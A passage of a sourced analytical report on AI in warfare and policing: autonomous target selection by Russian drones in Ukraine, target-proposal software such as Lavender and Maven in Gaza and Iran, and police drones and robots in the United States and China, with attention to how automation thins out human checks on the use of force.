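By the summer of 2026 Russia was also putting such software on the Molniya, a cheap drone that looks like a model aeroplane. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence ministry, said in July that Russia had begun to do this "on all fronts" (NV's *Russia adding AI to Molniya drones, Shahed integration next* (2026)). He added that Ukraine shoots down 30,000 Molniyas a month, counting those with and without AI.

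The best evidence so far that a machine selected a target in combat comes from a Molniya drone strike on 6 July 2026. The drone flew towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, crashed into a wall and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, reports that people had programmed it to fly to that station. Once it was close, software chose the exact target, most likely the propane tanks.

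The drones whose wreckage investigators recovered in the city had no antennas, so nobody could have been steering them by radio. They carried a Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer that costs a few hundred dollars. Ukrainian officials told Kramer that the data on the computer were unencrypted and included images of the terrain and code listing the kinds of objects to attack. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computer was its product, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026).

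Nvidia's confirmation of the computer's identity doesn't show what it did, since an identical computer could handle navigation alone. The public has to rely on Ukrainian officials for information about the code. Still, a missing antenna and a list of targets are much stronger evidence than anything from Libya. They also avoid UNIDIR's objection that nobody can tell an autonomous drone from a piloted one by watching it fly.

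On this evidence, nobody could call off the attack. But the headline's "guided entirely by AI" overstates the machine's role. A Russian chose to attack a civilian petrol station, which the laws of war forbid regardless of how the drone finds the tank. The software selected which part of the station to hit, but the drone could not get around a building to reach it. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, called it "a preprogrammed tool" that had been trained in virtual reality to track certain objects.

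Ukrainian officials say that, besides July's attack, Russia has aimed autonomous drones at fuel pumps and military recruitment centres in Zaporizhzhia. They have not published a total number of these attacks.

### What holds it back

Recognition is still the main technical problem. Propane tanks don't move or hide and look much alike, but soldiers hide under trees, and in Ukraine both armies use some of the same vehicles. Drones that attack anything in an area can therefore kill their own side's soldiers, especially where the front line is unclear and small groups slip past each other. UNIDIR expected drones like the Kargu-2 to fail constantly in complex surroundings.

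A drone also recognises only what its designers trained it to recognise. In January 2026 a small drone at a Swedish test site detected several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and dropped explosives on it. According to InternetUA's *Без втручання людей* (2026), people had set the mission's limits, and a pilot stood by with a working link but didn't intervene. The demonstration shows that a small drone can carry out the whole sequence from detection to attack, but it took place over snow, in conditions very different from those in a ruined town full of smoke and decoys.

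A computer like the one in Zaporizhzhia costs about as much as an FPV drone, so adding one could roughly double the price of a weapon that its crew expects to lose. The extra cost might be worth it if the computer more than doubled the number of hits, which it could do under heavy jamming but perhaps not elsewhere.

Ukraine's points scheme is a smaller obstacle. A drone without a link cannot send back video of its hit, so the unit gets no points unless another drone films it. Official counts could miss some of these attacks for the same reason.

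International law does not specifically ban such weapons, and countries have not agreed on a definition. In 2021 the ICRC asked governments to prohibit autonomous weapons that attack people or have unpredictable effects, and to limit the rest to certain targets, places and periods. It argued that this matched what armies were already doing. Some experts told Kramer the opposite, that future weapons should be required to have AI, because nothing checks what an ordinary shell is about to hit.

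Governments have lately been loosening the rules on autonomous weapons. In late September 2026, American and Russian diplomats got a provision on human control over lethal force removed from a UN draft, according to a Washington Post report cited in RBC-Ukraine's *Рік до війни без людей?* (2026). The United States is also revising its own directive on them, which originally included provisions on human control.

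### How common each level is

Ukrainian drone strike totals don't separate attacks by how much the software did. The table lists the cases above and the few available indications of scale.

| What people decide | What software does | Examples | How common in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target and the route, with a pilot steering throughout | Keeps the drone stable | Ordinary FPV drones, including those on cables | Probably most attack drones |
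| The target | Steers the last stretch | TFL-1 | Dozens of Ukrainian units use the TFL-1 |
| A place or area, and the kinds of object to hit | Picks the object and steers to it | The Zaporizhzhia Molniya, the "Terminator" trial | At most 1 percent of systems, by one estimate |

Deliveries give some idea of how common terminal guidance is. Auterion, an American-German company, announced in July 2025 that it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits by the end of the year, enough for less than 1 percent of the four million uncrewed systems Ukraine is thought to have made in 2025. The share with terminal guidance is probably higher now, because Auterion is only one supplier and use has grown since then. Nobody has published a figure for the share of strikes that use it.

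The estimate in the last row comes from the chief executive of a company in the industry, who says truly autonomous systems make up no more than 1 percent of those used in combat. This is one person's judgment and depends on what he counts as truly autonomous. But 1 percent of the 257,264 targets that Ukraine recorded as hit in October 2026 would be about 2,600, far more than the handful of attacks for which anyone has published evidence. The true number could be anywhere in between, or close to zero.

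Reports from the autumn need careful reading for this reason. In October Radio Svoboda ran the headline "Found it, hit it. Already without an operator" (*Знайшов – уразив* (2026)). The soldier quoted beneath it says that you might not even see the target, while the AI sees it from a kilometre away and marks it with a little square. The square is useful only to somebody looking at a screen, so he seems to be describing software that helps an operator find targets.

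### Zelensky's warning

President Zelensky told the UN General Assembly on 23 September 2026 that there was a real probability that artificial intelligence, and not only people, would be making battlefield decisions as early as the following year. "We need peace before we reach that point," he said, according to RBC-Ukraine. He also asked world leaders to deliberately slow weapons development.

According to his own officials, what he warned of had already happened eleven weeks earlier, when a Russian drone chose its target in Zaporizhzhia. He presumably meant that such decisions would become routine. He was also arguing for a quick end to the war, which gave him a reason to make the danger sound close.

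The Ukrainian Council of Defence Industry, which represents arms manufacturers, told RBC-Ukraine that the president was describing a trend already under way. It said that in most combat systems, software handles detection and calculation while a commander or operator decides whether to fire. Serhii Honcharov, the executive director of NAUDI, a separate association of defence companies, considered a year long enough for big changes because the battlefield can change greatly in three months. Dmytro Sofyna, who runs the AI company Winstars.AI, expected the first effect to be faster attacks. Several people now pass on and assess information between the sighting of a target and the attack, and he said software could cut that time severalfold.

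Manufacturers have an interest in telling the public that people remain in charge. McAuliffe (2026), a weapons expert who does not sell drones, agrees in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* that fully autonomous drones do not yet dominate the battlefield. McAuliffe finds it plausible that hundreds or thousands of them will be operating within the next few years, and worries that competition will push aside human judgment about civilians and proportionate force. That timetable is longer than Zelensky's, though better software and cheaper computers could reduce most of the obstacles.

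Drones that choose their own targets would change the makeup of a crew more than its size. The crew near Kupiansk needed four minutes to fly a drone to its target but less than two to launch another. If the drones hadn't needed a pilot, the crew could have had two or three in the air at once. Someone would still have to arm them, carry them out of the dugout and program in the area to attack. But those jobs take far less training than a pilot's, so a commander could replace anyone who refused much faster than today.

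## Software that proposes targets in Gaza and in the American Maven system

Israel has used target-proposal software in Gaza, and the United States used it on a large scale in its war with Iran in 2026. Analysts and staff officers use it at headquarters when they decide what or whom to attack. This happens before a weapon is launched, whereas a weapon that selects its target in flight takes a decision away from a pilot. Analysts and staff officers are far fewer than soldiers, but they often know who lives at an address or what a building is for, which a pilot with a set of coordinates does not.

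### How a list comes about

The software gathers intelligence from sources such as phone records, drone video, satellite images and intercepted messages, and links records about the same person or place. A model then compares each person or place with known examples, such as confirmed members of an armed group, and gives it a score or a label. Those that score above a threshold go onto a list. Someone approves or rejects each entry, and approved targets go to a unit that can attack them.

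Officers set the threshold. If they lower it, the software adds people it rates as less likely to be fighters, so the list gets longer and a larger share of it is probably wrong.

### Lavender and the Gospel

Most of what outsiders know about the Lavender system comes from +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’*, an April 2024 investigation in which the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham interviewed six intelligence officers who had served in the war. They said that the system rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Sharing a chat group with a known militant or changing phones every few months could raise someone's score. In the first weeks of the war, the system marked as many as 37,000 people, and their homes, for possible air strikes.

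About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred of the names by hand and found about 90 percent were correct. The army then allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the intelligence behind them. An error rate of 10 percent would mean 3,700 wrong names among 37,000. The 90 percent figure is uncertain, because one source said the system's training data included employees of Gaza's Hamas-run internal security ministry, whom he did not consider militants.

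According to the extract in Longreads (2024), one officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just enough to check that the target was a man. The armed groups have no women in their military wings, so a woman's name indicated a mistake. An officer making this check would notice the mistake if a fighter had given his phone to his wife, but not if he had given it to his brother.

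At 20 seconds each, 37,000 approvals would take about 206 hours, or just over five days for five officers working eight hours a day. At an hour each, they would take 185 officers 25 working days. These figures are illustrative, because the army has not published how many of the 37,000 names its officers approved, and other officers may have taken longer than 20 seconds.

The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposes buildings as targets. A former intelligence officer said it generated targets "almost automatically", according to The Conversation. A third system, called Where's Daddy?, alerted the army when someone marked by Lavender came home, according to the same source. Aviv Kochavi, who led the Israeli military until January 2023, said that the military used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that a machine produced 100 a day during the fighting of May 2021. About half of those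 were attacked. People may have rejected the others, or the air force may simply have been unable to keep up.

### The Israeli denial and later reporting

In a statement to the Guardian in April 2024, the Israeli military denied using artificial intelligence to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently.

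A Guardian report published about a week later undermined the first part of this denial. *IDF colonel discusses 'data science magic powder' for locating terrorists* describes a 2023 talk in which an officer from Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, said that the army had used software in 2021 to rank people by their similarity to known Hamas members. But he also said that people made the final decisions, which agrees with the rest of the denial.

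The New York Times supported another part of Abraham's account in *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters* (December 2024). It found that an order issued on 7 October 2023 let officers risk killing up to 20 civilians in a strike, even when the target was a low-ranking fighter. So there is good evidence that Israel had software for scoring people and permissive rules for strikes. The 20-second and 10 percent figures still come only from anonymous officers, and no outside body has audited them.

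### Twenty people and two thousand

The American equivalent is the Maven Smart System, which the company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. In 2024 US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed it data from 179 sources, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* Image-recognition models find possible targets in satellite pictures or drone video and put a yellow box around them. In the same program, a user can then select one, compare nearby aircraft or other weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, and order an attack.

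Much of the labour this saves is clerical. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said staff used to move detections by hand through eight or nine systems. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded the project, said analysts spent 97 percent of their time assembling data and 3 percent analysing it. If he is right, software that did all the assembling would let one analyst do the work of about 33 while spending as much time analysing each target as before.

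The best-known estimate of the saving is larger still, and comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) of how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven. The corps did so through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, in which soldiers practised the whole process from finding a target to firing at it, first in simulations and eventually with live rounds. Probasco's team interviewed participants and watched one exercise in June 2023. She reports that the corps, with roughly 20 people, matched the performance of the targeting cell in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had "more than two thousand staff members".

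Probasco doesn't define "performance" or explain how anyone measured it, and she was studying how the army developed the software, not how many staff it saved. The figure of 2,000 also seems to cover much more than a targeting cell. It probably comes from the U.S. Air Force's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), which puts the staff of the entire air operations centre at 1,966 on 21 March 2003. Orban's *Time-sensitive targeting adds combat flexibility* describes the centre's cell for urgent targets as a "25-person team", only five people more than the cell that used the software.

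That comparison may understate the staff time Maven saves, because the 25 relied on colleagues elsewhere in the centre for intelligence. But those colleagues also planned most of a campaign of more than 41,000 flights, which nobody in Scarlet Dragon had to do. The 20 soldiers also had uncounted help. At least 21 companies worked on the software, and some of their engineers sat beside the soldiers during exercises. War also continues overnight, so a post that one person fills in an exercise may need three. Maven probably saves a lot of staff time, but the ratio of 100 to one is not a reliable measure of how much.

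Cutting even 2,000 people would barely change the size of an army. The United States and its allies deployed 466,985 people for the invasion of Iraq, and the whole air operations centre made up 0.4 percent of that force. The number of people using Maven has also grown, from more than 20,000 in May 2025 to more than 100,000 by September 2026, according to Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, although many of them presumably have nothing to do with choosing targets.

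Army leaders hope that Maven will eventually let a unit make 1,000 decisions an hour, including decisions not to attack. Twenty people sharing these equally would each have 72 seconds per decision if they worked alone, or 36 seconds if two people had to check each one.

### Thirteen thousand targets in Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days, or about 340 a day, according to White House figures in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that AI had cut processes from hours or days to seconds, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*.

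CSIS calls the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, but the Air Force's figures for 2003 suggest the increase may have been smaller. In 30 days, the coalition in Iraq struck 19,898 aim points, or about 660 a day. An aim point is a single spot for a bomb to hit, and a large target can have several. Nearly four fifths of the aim points were in attacks on Iraqi ground forces or in support of coalition troops, where air crews and soldiers found many of the targets themselves. The other 140 or so a day were in planned strikes, which most resemble the campaign in Iran. On these figures, the Americans struck planned targets at least twice as fast in 2026, and perhaps several times as fast if the typical target in 2003 had many aim points. The number of available aircraft and missiles also affects the pace, so the difference can't all be credited to Maven.

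It is unclear how many of the targets came from software. Maven suggested "hundreds", according to a Washington Post report cited in The Decoder. Some later accounts say it suggested 1,000 on the first day, but they may have confused targets suggested with targets struck. The Pentagon has not said how many people reviewed the targets. By July, Cooper was reportedly telling Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted, although Iran was still fighting (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*).

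Evidence on accuracy is thin and partly out of date. Military Times reported that, in data published in 2024, Maven correctly identified objects about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. The software has improved since then. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that early use of AI targeting in Somalia reduced harm to civilians. Civilian harm there increased, but that alone doesn't show that the software caused it.

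### The school in Minab

The worst known error of the campaign came on its first day, when two Tomahawk missiles hit a girls' elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor counts 156 civilians killed, 120 of them children. The Pentagon has not published its investigation, but officials involved in it described the findings to Bloomberg. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's report, which lists other causes besides AI.

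American databases listed the site as military. By 2017 walls separated the school from the naval base next door, and a satellite image from 2018 showed a football pitch and playground markings. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main intelligence database. Under orders from the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, the Pentagon had also cut Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and nobody responsible for that work reviewed the site. Staff used Maven to do in minutes what had taken hours, and some of them expected it to flag outdated information.

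Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in the intelligence. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that former officials said much the same, and that they said the site was probably on a target list that people had compiled over decades. So Maven probably did not propose the school as a new target. It contributed by making it possible to process 1,000 targets in a day with hardly anyone assigned to check what else might be at each address.

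Hegseth cut the staff working on civilian harm across the Pentagon from about 200 to fewer than 20, for reasons unrelated to what software could do. Before Maven, a commander who made such cuts might still have had to slow down, because the remaining analysts needed hours for each target and could notice a playground in that time.

The software can also help people object to a target. The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* reports that after the Minab attack, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes, and that Maven can now flag inconsistencies in the intelligence and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. Pentagon officials stress that Maven neither selects nor removes targets by itself. A warning could give a hurried reviewer a reason to stop, which the reviewers of Minab lacked. But Maven still cannot correct the military's main databases,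 and reviewers might come to treat the absence of a warning as proof that a target is sound.

### Refusing with twenty seconds to decide

An officer with 20 seconds per name can still refuse to approve any names, but he can hardly pick out the one in 50 that he would object to if he knew more, because nothing on his screen sets it apart. *Gradual Disempowerment* counted the refusal of particular orders among the restraints on governments, and that restraint almost disappears at this speed. Colonel Kim in Seoul, by contrast, could keep the helicopters waiting while he asked what their flight was for.

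In *Rise and Kill First* (2018), the journalist Ronen Bergman describes a young officer in Unit 8200 whose job, in January 2003, was to report when people were inside a building in Gaza that the army planned to bomb. He concluded that the aim was to kill whoever was there, and refused to make the report. The strike depended on it, so it did not go ahead. Where's Daddy? now sends a similar alert automatically, and an officer who receives it does not have to find out who is at home.

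Nothing technical requires reviewers to work so quickly. Spending an hour on each of Lavender's 37,000 names would have taken 185 officers a month, which a large intelligence service could probably have managed if its commanders had been willing to wait. In Scarlet Dragon, soldiers had time to check the results and switched off algorithms that they noticed were becoming less accurate. But reviewers in real operations have an "exceedingly small" window to check whether a target is legitimate, according to Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, whom O'Connor quotes.

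Fast approval also makes an officer easier to replace. Someone who has studied a neighbourhood for years is hard to replace, but almost anyone can learn to check whether a name belongs to a man. If five people can approve the whole list and one refuses on grounds of conscience, the commander needs to find only one more. The operation still needs more than those five, because engineers have to keep the software and its data feeds running and pilots have to drop the bombs. But pilots depend on headquarters to tell them what they are attacking, so they cannot easily make up for a check that headquarters skipped.

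Staff who go along with an operation can still expose it later, as Abraham's six sources did, so a smaller staff means fewer potential witnesses. Maven has 100,000 users, but it can restrict what each one sees by role and clearance, so a commander could limit a particular target list to a few people.

Someone trying to seize power would find this kind of software most useful for locating people. With access to phone data and a system like Where's Daddy?, the plotters in Seoul might have found the politicians on their list without the intelligence official and the police chief who failed to help, but they would still have needed officers willing to make the arrests.

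## Police drones and robots in the United States and China

Neither the United States nor China has a machine in regular use that can make arrests, as far as has been publicly reported. Because arrests are more police work than army work, such a machine would reduce a ruler's dependence on people more than most of the drones flown in Ukraine. American police mostly use drones to view emergency scenes before officers arrive, and several Chinese cities have put robots on traffic duty.

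### From the emergency call to the patrol car

American police call their method "drone as first responder". Drones wait at fixed points around a city, often on roofs, and a pilot in a control centre launches one when an emergency call comes in, as CJTTEC's *Drone as First Responder*, a guide from an American criminal-justice testing centre, explains. Chula Vista, a Californian city near the Mexican border, started the first such programme in 2018. According to the Chula Vista Police Department (2026), the pilot there is an officer who hears emergency calls live and can send a drone before anyone has dispatched a patrol. In Campbell, also in California, a box opens and the drone follows a pre-programmed route to the call, a retired officer says in the FAA's *Drone Debrief*. (The FAA is the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American airspace.)

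A drone like Campbell's flies itself to the address, but a person still decides to launch it, watches the video and chooses whether to send a patrol. In 2019 callers in Chula Vista reported a man waving a gun, and the drone's pilot saw him light a cigarette with it. The officers on their way learned that the gun was a lighter before they met him, but they still went. In October 2023 a drone found a burning car after callers had given the wrong location, and officers pulled the driver out.

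### Calls that drones close

By 8 May 2026, Chula Vista's police drones had flown 25,000 missions. They arrived before officers on 17,170 of those missions, and 4,629 missions did not require a patrol unit.

The best evidence from elsewhere is a randomised trial in Montgomery County, Maryland, which the University of South Carolina's *Early research on drones used as first responders reveals potential* describes as the world's first. Scott Mourtgos, a criminologist who spent 20 years as a police officer, ran its first phase from December 2025 to April 2026. Pilots decided that 19.5 percent of the calls drones responded to did not need anyone to attend in person. NationGraph's *A Police Drone Can Reach a 911 Call in 64 Seconds* gives a lower share for a pilot scheme in Los Angeles. The highest share, from Schenectady, New York, appears in the National League of Cities' *Policing Smarter From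 Above* (2026), which the drone manufacturer Brinc wrote. The early figure for Chula Vista comes from its police department's *A New Approach to Mentally Ill Calls for Service in Chula Vista* (2020).

| Programme | Drone flights | Closed without an officer | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chula Vista, to 2020 | about 2,500 | 24% | The police |
| Chula Vista, to May 2026 | 25,000 | 19% | The police |
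| Montgomery County | 652 | 19.5% | University researcher |
| Los Angeles | 3,000 | 10% | NationGraph |
| Schenectady | about 1,500 | 33% | Drone manufacturer |

Schenectady's police set up their programme specifically to clear calls, such as property checks and hang-ups, which could explain the high share even if Brinc did not exaggerate it. But an officer might have settled some of those calls by telephone, and in those cases the drone did not save a journey.

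San Francisco's police planned a test in 2026 that could help answer this. According to *Trial Phoenix* (Coles, 2026), pilots would flip a coin for each suitable low-priority call to decide whether to send a drone, and the department would compare waiting times and outcomes. It expected about 2,500 such calls a month. The design is sound in principle, but the pilots flipping the coins are part of the programme being tested, which could bias the results.

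All these percentages are shares of drone flights, and drone flights are a small part of police work. Chula Vista's drones flew to 4,600 calls in 2023, or 5 percent of the department's calls for service, according to Government Technology. If the drones closed a fifth of those calls alone, that was about 1 percent of all calls. That share has probably fallen since, because the drones have been flying less. The department took 28 months to go from 10,000 missions to 20,000, then 22 months to fly the next 5,000, so the monthly average dropped from about 360 to about 230. The department has not explained the drop.

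### Pilots in Las Vegas

The Las Vegas Metropolitan Police Department runs a much larger programme. Its drone supplier, Skydio, says the department flew more than 10,000 missions in 2025 and now averages about 1,700 a month. In *Drone as First Responder*, Saggiomo, the lieutenant in charge, lists two sergeants, six officers who fly and ten civilian pilots. Each of the 16 pilots therefore flies an average of about 106 missions a month, or roughly five per shift.

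If 10 to 20 percent of those flights save a visit, as in Los Angeles and Montgomery County, and each visit would have taken two officers an hour, Las Vegas would save 340 to 680 hours of officers' time a month. That is the work of two to five people, and 18 people run the drones. The hour is a guess, but the saved visits aren't enough to justify the staff on their own. The pilots also help with calls that officers do attend, for example by showing that one car is enough.

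In Montgomery County, response times also improved on calls that no drone attended, which Mourtgos takes as a sign that drones relieve patrol officers of work. But the drones closed only about 127 calls in five months, less than one a day, in a county of more than a million people. That seems too few to speed up responses to all the other calls, so the improvement may have another cause.

The evidence that drones arrive faster is stronger. The median drone in the trial arrived 4.6 minutes after the call, compared with 12.3 minutes for a patrol. NationGraph gives an average of 64 seconds for the same county, perhaps because it measures from take-off. Chula Vista's average of 97 seconds covers only the flights on which the drone beat the patrol. Axios' *How San Diego police are using AI-powered drones* (2025) gives a more useful comparison for the city, with four to five minutes for drones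 and six to nine for officers.

### A thousand waivers

Federal rules normally require someone to keep a drone in sight, so many departments had to station an observer on a roof for every flight. Montgomery County still did so during the trial. At the end of 2024 the police in Fort Wayne, Indiana, received the first waiver that let them fly without a rooftop observer, according to Government Technology's *FAA Flexible Drone Waivers Offer Boost for First Responders*.

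The FAA made such waivers much easier to get in the spring of 2025. A department can now apply to fly up to 200 feet near buildings and other obstacles, or up to 400 feet if it has equipment that detects other aircraft (Unmanned Aerial Online's *What a Drone-as-First-Responder Waiver Requires, Section by Section* (2026)). The digital-rights group EFF reports that more than 1,000 police, fire and emergency agencies had obtained one by February 2026, while the FAA had issued 976 in the previous seven years. Police1 puts the earlier total at just over 50 from 2018 to 2024, perhaps because the two sources count different kinds of permission, but approvals sped up greatly on either count.

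A department with a waiver doesn't necessarily fly drones, though. NationGraph counts over 200 cities that launched programmes in less than a year after the change. That is little more than 1 percent of the country's roughly 17,500 state and local police agencies, though it probably includes some large ones. More cities are still joining. Cree (2026), in *Tucson launches drone response program for some 911 calls*, reports that Tucson, Arizona, has begun a one-year trial in which drones should reach fires, serious crashes and swift-water rescues within two to three minutes.

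The newest waivers let one pilot fly several drones at once. By March 2026, 14 agencies had them, including the Las Vegas police, according to DroneXL (2026). The FAA still reviews such requests from public safety agencies case by case (Autonomy Global's *FAA Sharpens Drone Rules for First Responders*). The waivers may save only a modest amount of labor. Software already does most of the flying on the way to a call, and most of the pilot's effort probably goes into watching the scene and talking to the caller or the officers, which one person could do for three burglar alarms at once but probably not for three fights.

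### Filling vacancies or adding cameras

Police chiefs often present drones as an answer to staff shortages. Captain Tony Galladora started Montgomery County's programme because of years of unfilled vacancies. Skydio quotes the police chief of Redmond, Washington, as saying that drones had cut ground responses by 25 percent. The trial supports a weaker claim, since its drones spared officers a journey on only about a fifth of drone flights.

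Officers also attended the other four fifths of calls, where the drone added a camera. The camera can protect people, as it did the man with the lighter, but it also means that police film many more homes and gardens than they used to. EFF points out that a drone can look into backyards and through windows without anyone below noticing, and that leaked footage from San Francisco showed drones watching innocent people for minutes at a time. It adds that Flock Safety, a supplier, has given its drones the ability to read licence plates.

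Many of the flights have little to do with violent crime. In the first years of drone flights in Chula Vista, over half were for people causing a disturbance or needing a psychological evaluation. In a review presented in Berkeley, California, CLJC found no empirical basis for buying such drones and recommended against it. It acknowledged, however, that its comparisons of clearance rates could not establish cause.

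Chula Vista and Montgomery County say they don't use drones for general patrol, and both publish their drones' flight paths. Montgomery County's drones also don't record sound or use facial recognition. These limits are policies, which a department could change without buying more drones or hiring more pilots.

Evaluations so far have measured response times and closed calls, which the police hoped to improve, but not how many bystanders the cameras record or what happens to the video. The evidence that drones add surveillance therefore comes mostly from individual incidents and from what the equipment can do. Even so, drones add a view of the scene far more often than they replace an officer's visit, so they will ease a city's police vacancies only slightly while producing a lot of video.

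### Dallas, San Francisco and New York

American police have also used ground robots for decades, mainly to dispose of bombs. On 7 July 2016 a gunman in Dallas killed five police officers and then took cover in a college building. After hours of negotiation, officers put about a pound of plastic explosive on a bomb-disposal robot, drove it by remote control to a wall near him and detonated the charge. The blast killed him, and he was apparently the first person American police had killed with a robot.

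The robot replaced the officers who would have had to go round a corner under fire. But the police chief still had to approve the plan, and other officers had to prepare the charge, drive the robot and detonate the charge. Any of them could have refused, though few would have wanted to just after a man had shot their colleagues.

San Francisco's police asked for explicit permission to do something similar in 2022. On 29 November the city's Board of Supervisors voted 8–3 to let police use robots to kill in extreme cases, with the approval of a senior commander. After protests, the board reversed its decision a week later and sent the proposal back to a committee. The police kept their robots, which had no guns but could carry explosives, without permission to use them to kill.

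In September 2023, New York City began using the K5, a 400-pound wheeled robot made by Knightscope, to patrol the Times Square subway station at night. It had cameras and a button for calling for help, but it couldn't climb stairs, and police officers accompanied it. Those officers couldn't patrol elsewhere, so the K5 probably increased the number of people needed to watch the station. The city withdrew it in February 2024.

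Since then American police have bought robots mostly to enter dangerous places. Bloomberg reported in late 2025 that more than 60 bomb squads and SWAT teams in the United States and Canada were using Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics. In March 2024 a man barricaded in a house in Barnstable, Massachusetts, shot a Spot that the state police had sent in ahead of officers.

In September 2024, according to news reports, police in Lubbock, Texas, used a remotely operated robot to put tear gas into a motel room where an armed man was holding out. The robot drove onto him when he tried to leave, and officers then took him into custody. The robot may have held him for a moment, as an officer would during an arrest, but it could not have handcuffed him, searched him or taken him to jail.

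### Robots at Chinese crossroads

Fifteen wheeled robots have directed traffic in Hangzhou, in eastern China, since 1 May 2026. They make hand signals in time with the traffic lights and tell riders to put on a helmet or move back behind the line. If someone ignores three reminders, the robot sends a record to a police centre (People's Daily Online, *Meet China's first robot traffic police squad*, 2026). Officers there decide what to do, because the robots cannot stop, fine or detain anybody (Popa, *China's robot traffic police can do almost everything except stop you*, 2026).

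The manufacturer, SUPCON, says the robots work from 7 a.m. to 6 p.m. and move between set positions without remote control (AsiaOne's *China puts robocops on traffic duty, minus the arrest powers* (2026), a Reuters report). By that account, they signal and give warnings autonomously. Their signals only repeat the traffic lights, so they are useful mainly for giving warnings and answering tourists' questions.

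The published figures suggest that the robots went from being a display to something more like regular duty over the summer. According to a report from late June, the 15 robots had worked a total of 647.7 hours, or about 46 minutes a day each if that covered the full eight weeks. The same report counted 25,000 warnings, at a rate of one every 103 seconds. By August, SUPCON claimed more than 170,000. At the June rate, the additional warnings would have taken each robot about five hours a day. Reuters could not verify SUPCON's figures, and the Hangzhou traffic police did not respond to its questions.

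A robot has handled the morning rush hour at one junction in Longgang, a district of Shenzhen, since 6 March. Shenzhen Daily's *Humanoid robot now running traffic duty in Longgang* (2026) reports that it works with no traffic police on site, and the feature *Across China* describes this as "substituting technology for police manpower". If an officer used to stand there every morning, the robot has replaced part of a police job. The authorities also plan to use robots to help with drunk-driving checks and at the scene of accidents. *AI-powered "RoboCops" take up traffic duties in Chinese cities* describes a robot in Wuhu that was telling cyclists to keep to their lane in January.

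Other appearances look like publicity. On 30 April a humanoid robot capable of spinning kicks joined special police on a street patrol in Shenzhen while residents stopped to watch (Guangzhou Daily's *Shenzhen's upgraded humanoid patrol robot hits the streets* (2026)). In July two humanoids directed traffic outside an AI conference in Shanghai, according to Xinhua's *Humanoid robots guide traffic on Shanghai streets* (2026). In November People's Daily Online's *Robots serve, patrol streets in S China's Shenzhen* (2026) showed some robots patrolling Shenzhen and others serving food as the city prepared for a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The robots at the Hangzhou Marathon on 1 November are harder to classify, because they did useful work, monitoring junctions and patrolling set routes, but only for a single event (Zhang (2026), in *Humanoid robot traffic police on duty at 2026 Hangzhou Marathon*).

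The Chinese robot that comes closest to using force is the RT-G, a 125-kilogram ball with cameras, facial recognition, tear gas and a gun that fires nets. heise online's *Fighting crime* says that it can incapacitate wanted criminals or alert officers to them. eWeek's *China Tests Autonomous ‘Spherical’ Robot Police Unit in Cities* (2026) presents it as already on patrol, but the videos that made it famous date from 2024 and show it being tested beside police officers in Wenzhou, apparently under remote control, as Kowatek noticed. None of these accounts mentions it catching anyone. Its net could stop someone from running away, but an officer would still have to come and remove the net.

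### The work left to officers

China has very few police robots compared with its number of officers. In August SUPCON counted nearly 50 of its traffic robots in about eight cities and expected almost 200 by the end of the year. China has roughly 2 million police officers, not counting its many auxiliaries, so even 200 robots would mean one for every 10,000 officers.

The United States had about 788,000 full-time state and local officers in 2018, according to the Bureau of Justice Statistics. That is about one for every 420 people, compared with one for every 700 in China. The political scientist Suzanne Scoggins found in *Policing China* (2021) that local Chinese police stations were short of staff and money, which may help explain why cities there like the idea of using machines to watch junctions all day.

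American departments have shortages too. A survey by the Police Executive Research Forum found that large departments still had over 5 percent fewer officers in January 2024 than in January 2020. Most of the drone programmes came later, so drones can't have caused the drop, but the shortage is one reason departments buy them. Chula Vista had only 270 officers in 2022, according to the US Justice Department's COPS Office, and now has 46 drones, according to UAS Vision's *Inside Chula Vista's Drone Program*.

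Those drones have helped with 4,138 arrests, but officers had to make each one. Officers also have to carry out searches, because the machines that police use can look round a room before officers enter but still can't empty drawers or pockets. Electronic locks and cameras let fewer guards watch more prisoners, but people still have to feed the prisoners, give them medical care and sometimes separate them.

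Crowd control may be easier to partly automate, because the police often want people to leave rather than to detain them. A drone can broadcast an order to disperse and might enforce it by dropping tear gas. The authorities in Haiti have gone much further and used explosive drones against gangs. But a drone cannot form a line across a street or carry away people who sit down and refuse to move.

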